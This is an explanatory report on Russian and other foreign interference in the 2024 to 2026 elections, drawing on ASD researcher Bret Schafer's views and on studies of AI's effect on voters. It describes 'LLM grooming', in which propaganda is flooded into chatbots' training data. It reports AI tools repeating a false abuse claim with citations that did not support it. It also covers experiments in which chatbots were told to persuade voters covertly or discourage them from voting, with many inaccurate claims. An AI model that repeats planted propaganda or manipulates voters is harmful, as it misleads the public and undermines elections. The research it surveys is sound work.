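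*Catch Me If EU Can*, a later ASD study from the German Marshall Fund, found better evidence of intent in the Russian outlets' own behavior. It examined every link that the official X and Telegram accounts of RT and Sputnik, another state outlet, posted in seven languages during 2024, and found 308 links to mirror sites, duplicate accounts and podcasts. These were much more common in German, French, English and Spanish than in Arabic, Serbian or Portuguese, whose main audiences live where the outlets are not blocked. RT's German service posted a cartoon mocking the censors chasing its mirror sites.

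Alliance4Europe's *Sanctioned but Thriving* (2024), to which ASD contributed cases, reported that of the platforms the group had alerted to sanctioned Russian and Belarusian material, only TikTok had removed it.

### Polish blogs and the European Parliament elections

An English-language search would not have found the copying in Poland. The University of Amsterdam's *UvA researchers discover how Polish news sites launder Russian propaganda* (2024) names Rogers, Koronska and Lukrecija Neverovskaja as the researchers who investigated three Polish blogs, Lega Artis, News na Dziś and Daily Blitz. They used ASD's methods, but Schafer was not one of the named researchers.

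Lega Artis presented itself as the blog of a law firm. It first attracted attention with conspiracy theories about the pandemic, and in February 2022 it became an "independent informational portal" hostile to Ukraine. By early 2024 it had nearly 10,000 page views a day, according to the German Marshall Fund's *From Russia With Spin*. About 970 of its 3,066 articles also appeared on Daily Blitz, and 384 appeared on News na Dziś. All three blogs used the same Google AdSense account, which collects a site's advertising revenue.

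To find the source, the researchers translated a sample of Lega Artis articles about Zelenskyy into Russian and searched for the translated text. Every article in the sample matched one from Russian state media, mostly the news agency RIA Novosti. The blogs had changed the pictures and left out the source. The shared account is good evidence that the same people ran or profited from all three blogs, but it does not connect them to the Russian government. The sample was also small and chosen for its subject, so it can't be used to estimate how much of the blog's output came from Russian state media.

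Schafer's recorded comments on the June 2024 European Parliament elections are few. Hockstader's Washington Post column *Russia is flooding Europe with disinformation. The U.S. elections are next*, published shortly before the vote, quotes him on why Russia was so active: "The motivation is clear, and there's no real fear of being caught." Schafer added that the West had already imposed sanctions, so the threat of more meant little. This is consistent with his later view of the platform bans, since sanctions can make RT harder to find even if they fail to deter Russia.

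Less is known about what Schafer told the Greek press. The German Marshall Fund's *Russian Propaganda Through Websites and In Greece* is a notice of a press item that linked an increase in propaganda to the elections, and the Alliance for Securing Democracy lists an interview with the Greek broadcaster SKAI on the same subject. Neither quotes him, so they show that he discussed Greece but not what he thought.

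Other researchers did find activity aimed at Greek readers by Pravda, a network of websites that republish Russian propaganda in many languages. EDMO's *Russian disinformation network Pravda tries a new route* (2024) reported that someone in Moscow had registered a new web address for the network on 23 May, two weeks before the vote, and that the site had versions in Greek and other European languages. The German Marshall Fund's *New Proxy, Same as the Old Proxy*, a later ASD article on Poland, argued that Pravda makes Russian state views visible where search engines and AI systems would normally exclude them.

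### Chatbots and hidden sources

A hidden origin matters more when chatbots answer questions from web pages. A search engine shows readers the name of each site it lists, while a chatbot combines several pages into one answer and may show its sources only as small citations. A user who checks a citation to the San Francisco Telegraph still won't learn that the text came from RT. Several copies of one article could also look like several outlets that agree. A developer can exclude RT.com, but the copies remain, as they did in the Belgian searches. Developers could, however, compare pages with known RT articles before using them, which ordinary readers have no practical way to do.

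Schafer's complaint about missing context also applies to chatbots, but he is not on record as saying so. He later spoke at an event on AI and foreign interference, alongside officials from the European Parliament's research service and the EU's diplomatic service. The German Marshall Fund's announcement, *AI and Foreign Interference*, lists the Information Laundromat and deepfakes among the topics but does not include his remarks.

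In October 2026, more than 850,000 people viewed a video falsely accusing James Talarico of sexual abuse in its first day, before X suspended the account that had posted it. The next morning NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Three of them, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot, repeated the claim, and AI Overview cited pages that did not mention it. The research company Graphika and others traced the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblower videos, which had made a similar accusation against Tim Walz in 2024.

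Jessica Brandt's article for the Council on Foreign Relations attributes this to a "data void", a period when a claim is circulating but reliable outlets have published nothing about it, so a chatbot has little to draw on except the false story. She calls chatbots Russia's newest channel for laundering its material, though she adds that Storm-1516 may have benefited by accident. She also claims that chatbots help such material reach a much broader audience than any social media post could. That is harder to accept, because the only audience figure she gives is for the post on X.

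Google and Microsoft had announced election safeguards in September. Brandt wants chatbots to warn users when information on a subject is scarce. Such a warning would help more in a case like the Talarico video than the methods ASD used against RT. The Information Laundromat finds copies by comparing them with articles RT published under its own name, but Storm-1516 never published the video under a Russian name.

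## How much effect the interference had and what was learned

Whether foreign interference worked in 2024 depends on whether success means producing a lot of content, reaching many people, changing beliefs, or changing votes or trust in the result. Each needs its own evidence. Investigators can measure production by counting accounts, articles and videos. To measure reach, they need the number of real people who saw the material, which view counts only approximate because they include repeat views, fake accounts and people who could not vote in the election. To show a change in belief, researchers must compare people who saw the material with similar people who did not, ideally with both groups assigned at random. Showing an effect on votes requires the same comparison using turnout or ballots cast, and showing an effect on trust requires surveys that repeat the same questions over time.

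Most of the published evidence about foreign interference in 2024 concerns what the operations produced. There is less evidence about how many people they reached, and it suggests that the bot farm, Storm-2035 and the other AI-assisted operations had small audiences. Very little of the published evidence measures how a particular foreign operation affected beliefs or votes, so judgments about those effects rest mainly on general research into persuasion.

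### The three periods

About two weeks before the election, in the German Marshall Fund's *What to Watch*, Schafer distinguished three periods in which false information can do harm. Before the election, it can affect how people vote; on election day, how officials run the election; and immediately afterwards, confidence in the result. He was "without question" most concerned about the last period, particularly if the result was "extremely close".

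His reason was that in 2020 people had prepared for claims of a stolen election but not for how "pervasive and enduring" those claims would become. He cited polls suggesting that as many as half of Americans now believed elections could be stolen. With that belief so widespread, people would probably treat ordinary glitches, delays and honest mistakes as proof of fraud. He thought doubts about the election's integrity were inevitable, and said he would watch how far parts of the media, the parties and, "most importantly, the candidates themselves" encouraged those doubts.

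He did not mention any foreign state in that statement. He indirectly explained why a year later, in an interview for *AI, propaganda, and the future of democracy* (2025), a programme from WXXI, a public broadcaster in Rochester, New York. He said Russian operators take nearly all their divisive material from Americans and try to spread it further, and he called them "vultures on the internet". On this view, a forged video of ballot fraud matters mostly because many Americans already expect fraud, and candidates and broadcasters do far more than Russia to create that expectation.

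### What happened in each period

Russian operators began trying to create doubt about the count before election day. In late October a video appeared to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, destroying mail ballots marked for Trump. Michigan Public reported that the envelopes and ballots were not the kind the county uses. Schafer's colleague Rachael Dean Wilson wrote that local election officials and law enforcement had debunked the video within three hours of it circulating online. On 25 October US officials said that Russia had made and spread the video.

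A week later the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the FBI and CISA blamed Russia for another video, in which people claiming to be from Haiti said they were voting illegally in several Georgia counties. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian influence network produces videos falsely depicting 2024 election fraud* (2024), each of the two videos drew hundreds of thousands of views on X. The entry also cites a CNN investigation that found a registered Russian agent in Australia had paid an American influencer $100 to post one of these fakes. The influencer did not know whom he was working for. RT had allegedly used the same method with Tenet Media, at far greater expense.

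More fakes followed on 4 and 5 November. DFRLab's *Investigation* (2024) describes videos with stiff, apparently AI-generated narration, one of which included a possibly AI-generated recording of the FBI director, Christopher Wray, saying that voter fraud had overwhelmed his agency. The videos closely resembled the work of Operation Overload, a campaign that other researchers had attributed to Russia. On the evening of election day the FBI identified three more fake videos and press releases, according to NPR's *FBI reports new hoax videos* (2024). Hoax bomb threats sent by email did more to disrupt voting, though they required no AI and only had to reach the officials who opened them. The FBI said many of the threats came from Russian email domains, and they briefly emptied some polling places in Georgia.

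Schafer discussed the fake fraud videos on CNN, but the Alliance for Securing Democracy's one-sentence notice of the appearance does not quote him.

The outcome did not test Schafer's main fear. Trump, who had refused to accept defeat in 2020, won 312 electoral votes to Harris's 226, and Harris conceded the next day. His lead in Pennsylvania was about 120,000 votes, too large for a handful of disputed ballots to matter. On election day Trump had alleged large-scale cheating in Philadelphia, which local officials denied, but he dropped the subject after he won. By then hundreds of thousands of people may have seen the forged videos, yet no dispute on the scale of 2020 followed. This fits Schafer's judgment that candidates matter more than forgers, but it is only one election, and a narrow Trump defeat would have been a much harder test.

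The claims about 2020 endured, as he had said. In July 2026 Trump alleged in a televised address that China had tried to influence that election. James Lindsay noted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* that Trump offered no evidence that elections had been disrupted.

### Research on AI's effect in 2024

*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), a review published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the fullest case that people overestimated AI. Simon and Altay break the usual fear into three steps: AI must produce more misinformation, the misinformation must reach people and hold their attention, and then it must persuade them. They regard the second step as the main bottleneck, much as OpenAI and DiResta had, and add that voters already face more political messages than they can absorb.

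The counts they collected from around the world are low. In India, researchers found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages. The Alan Turing Institute confirmed 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the EU and French elections combined. In the United States, the News Literacy Project found that about 6% of the examples of election misinformation it gathered involved AI. Real material taken out of context was by far the most common type. Meta said AI accounted for less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms during the year's elections.

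Like the company reports on covert operations, these figures exclude whatever nobody detected, and a low share of all misinformation can still include one item that millions of people saw. Simon and Altay's argument about persuasion depends less on such counts. They cite a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, a campaign showed more than 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with very little effect on turnout. If professional campaigns have so little effect with that much exposure, a foreign account with few followers is unlikely to do better.

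They conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects of AI on elections but not subtle ones. They also argue that if AI had swayed many voters, it would have left traces such as unexplained gaps between polls and results. This is reasonable for large effects, but polls routinely miss by two or three points, so a shift of half a point in one state could go unnoticed.

Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, argue that nobody has enough data to say how much AI mattered. Their Brookings commentary appeared four months before Simon and Altay's review and responded to earlier claims that 2024 was "the AI election that wasn't". Their team had tried to build an archive of AI use in American political communication. Consultants submitted very few examples, so research assistants had to search Meta's and Google's advertising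 libraries by hand for a small line of text reading "digitally created". The downloadable data did not include the label, so they could not filter for it. After several months they had 71 examples, and three comparable databases each held fewer than 100.

Simon and Altay quote these researchers' finding that AI was not widely used to deceive voters, and also call for much better data. The two sets of conclusions differ mainly in how much weight they give to older research on persuasion. Brennen and colleagues are right that 71 examples cannot show how common AI content was. But their objection does not apply to the field experiments, which give good reason to doubt that AI content had a large effect on votes, however much of it there was. Those experiments are less informative about Schafer's third period, because most of them measured support for candidates rather than whether people believed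 the vote count.

### The chatbot experiments

Two experiments published in December 2025 challenged the idea that political persuasion is always weak. Both tested persuasion through conversation, which foreign operations hardly used in 2024.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,306 Americans recruited in late August and early September 2024. Each exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Harris or Trump and adapted its arguments to the person's stated views. Participants rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100 before and after the exchange. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in Nature, puts the average shift at about 2 to 3 points, more than the usual effect of political advertising. About a third of the shift remained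 a month later.

The chatbots also changed what people said they would do. The share of participants who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after they talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, and the corresponding rise for Trump was 1.4 points. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reported that the researchers had also told the chatbots to discourage the opposing candidate's supporters from voting. Those supporters did not become less likely to say they would vote, but supporters of the chatbot's own candidate became somewhat more likely to say so.

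The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections. Canadians who talked to a chatbot supporting the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, were nearly 10 points more likely to say they would vote for him than those whose chatbot supported his Liberal rival, Mark Carney. David Rand, one of the researchers, told 404 Media that Americans already knew a lot about Harris and Trump, so new arguments moved them less. In Canada, the effect for Poilievre fell sharply when the researchers told the chatbot to avoid facts and evidence.

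*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in Science by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, examined what makes a chatbot persuasive. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. The researchers then compared participants' opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o shifted opinion by 6.1 percentage points, and a conversation with the same model shifted it by about 9. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The models were most persuasive when they included many checkable claims in their answers.

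Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most effective model, instructions and training would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. They also found that a small, freely available model could be as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o once they added a system that chose the most persuasive of several possible replies. A foreign state could run such a model on its own computers, beyond the reach of OpenAI's safeguards and account bans.

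A shift in an experiment does not establish a similar effect on an election. The researchers paid people to take part, and according to Nature Asia (2025), participants in Lin and colleagues' study knew that the AI would try to persuade them. A voter at home can end the chat, and will also hear from the other campaign, friends and the news. Much of the effect fades within a month. Participants reported how they intended to vote, which is easy to change, and the Science study measured opinions on issues, which are often easier to shift than a choice between two famous candidates.

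Reach makes the largest difference. Suppose a conversation moves 2 voters in every 100 from one candidate to the other. To reverse Trump's lead of about 120,000 in Pennsylvania, an operator would have had to move about 60,000 people. That would have taken three million conversations in a state where about seven million people voted. No operation exposed in 2024 came close to that number. In a contest decided by a few hundred votes, around ten thousand conversations might be enough.

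Later work has begun to test whether AI can change people's behaviour as well as their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested whether AI models could get people to sign real British petitions. The researchers told the models to hide their persuasive intent, which is closer to how a covert operation would work, and compared the results with conversations about neutral subjects such as recycling. But someone still had to bring the participants to the chatbot.

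### Schafer's view of AI in 2025

Schafer spoke to WXXI a month before the two experiments appeared, and he sounded more concerned about AI than he had in June 2024. He said AI had radically changed his field over the previous three years. Russian trolls had once done the work by hand, but AI now let them produce more, faster and with greater sophistication. He compared the change to "Ford in the information age".

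He still held his earlier view of deepfakes. He said they were becoming more common but still appeared "less often than I think has been the concern", and that the most successful campaigns still relied on "old school tactics" such as false captions and dates. A real photograph with the wrong date takes no skill to use and is harder for automated systems to detect than a fabricated one. Fake audio worried him most, because listeners have no visual clues that something is wrong. He expected video to become equally convincing within five years at most, possibly one or two.

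Schafer's comments changed most clearly on distribution. In 2024, his recorded comments on AI concerned whether fakes were needed to mislead people. In 2025, he described how Russia tries to fill chatbots' training data with its own version of events, a practice called LLM grooming. Operators publish the same story repeatedly on websites they don't expect anyone to visit, so that AI models will absorb it and repeat it to people who ask neutral questions. He said that if people don't see a message, "it doesn't matter". His view of fake videos had stayed much the same, but he had come to see AI as a way of reaching people. He gave no figures for how many voters received such answers, so his concern about chatbots is based on a plausible way of reaching an audience rather than a measured effect.

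Schafer said "who knows" whether the fake recording from Slovakia's 2023 election had changed the outcome, but guessed that it had put off at least one voter somewhere. Simon and Altay also call its effect unclear, and point to distrust of institutions and existing pro-Russian feeling as more likely explanations for the result.

### Romania's annulled election

Romania is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that online interference had little effect in 2024. Călin Georgescu, a nationalist critical of NATO whom most polls had put below 10%, won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November with about 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. On 4 December the president released intelligence documents describing a coordinated TikTok campaign for Georgescu that involved payments to influencers and thousands of accounts that became active shortly before the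 vote. Two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the election, citing undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technology and AI.

Simon and Altay would expect a large effect to leave this sort of gap between polls and results. The documents are good evidence that coordinated content was produced, and Georgescu's videos clearly reached a great many people. But the documents do not show how many voters were won over by the coordinated accounts rather than by his own message or anger at the main parties. Russia's part is also disputed. The intelligence services compared the campaign to Russian methods, but the documents published at the time did not prove that Moscow ran it. Romanian journalists later reported that a campaign paid for by a mainstream party had ended up promoting Georgescu.

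The repeat election in May 2025 offers some further evidence that demand for a candidate like Georgescu did not depend on one TikTok campaign. The authorities had barred him from standing, but another nationalist, George Simion, won the first round with about 41% of the vote before losing the runoff to Nicușor Dan. A court can reasonably annul a vote because a candidate broke the rules, even without proof that the violation changed the result. But annulment is drastic and can damage the confidence in elections that Schafer wanted to protect.

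Schafer discussed Slovakia at some length in the WXXI interview but did not mention Romania, so it is unclear from the interview whether he thought the court was right.

### Exposure, deterrence and the cuts before 2026

American officials had learned from 2016, when critics accused the government of withholding what it knew about Russian interference. ABC News' *Foreign threats to the US election are on the rise* described how officials named operations in 2024 while these were still running. Before the vote, David Salvo, then a co-managing director of ASD, wondered whether the intelligence agencies would react in time to fakes about polling places. They did, usually within days and on election day within hours. Tuquero (2024) also called the response swift in *Russian influence operations intensified ahead of Election Day*. The response gave journalists and voters a reliable correction,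 but there is no count of how many viewers of the Bucks County video also learned that it was fake.

Exposure did not make Russia stop. The Justice Department seized Doppelganger's domains and charged two RT employees in early September, and the fake ballot videos appeared over the next two months. By the final days Russia had stopped pretending that it was not interfering, according to The New York Times' *How Russia Openly Escalated Its Election Interference Efforts* (2024). Schafer had said before the European elections that Russia did not fear being caught, and its conduct that autumn supported his view. The three Iranians charged with hacking the Trump campaign remained at large. It is harder to know whether the charges discouraged other operations, since cancelled operations leave no public trace. Seizing domains and closing accounts also takes time and money from the operators, even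 if they return.

The federal government then dismantled much of this system. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and CISA put staff who worked on election disinformation on leave. In April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation, and in August the director of national intelligence announced that she would scale back the Foreign Malign Influence Center. Supporters of the cuts argued that such offices had helped censor Americans. Schafer told WXXI that the Biden administration had made mistakes in privately pressing social media companies to remove posts, and that future contacts should be more transparent. But he rejected the claim that it had systematically censored conservatives. He preferred to have independent auditors examine how the platforms work, much as they examine banks, without ruling on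 which posts are true.

Foreign activity continued as the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 approached. Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, cited people familiar with US intelligence who said Russia had been more aggressive than China or Iran. Officials feared that these states would use AI to plan whole campaigns and choose audiences, though it was not clear that they were already doing so against the midterms. Sources quoted by DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, said that cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry was weakening. O'Neill (2026), in *Foreign Threats to U.S. Elections Are Maturing Faster Than the Defenses*, was unsure whether US election security could adapt as quickly as foreign capabilities were growing.

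The Bucks County case suggests that the hardest part of the defence to replace is the ability to identify who made a fake. County officials could expose the video without federal help, but they could not have established that Russia made it. Tisler (2026) observed in *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* that by September 2026 the public was relying heavily on technology companies and independent monitors for information about foreign tactics. That October, private researchers traced the Talarico video to a Russia-linked group. Such researchers can follow accounts, websites and styles of video, but they cannot intercept communications or compel a company to hand over payment records, which is how the FBI obtained much of its evidence in 2024.
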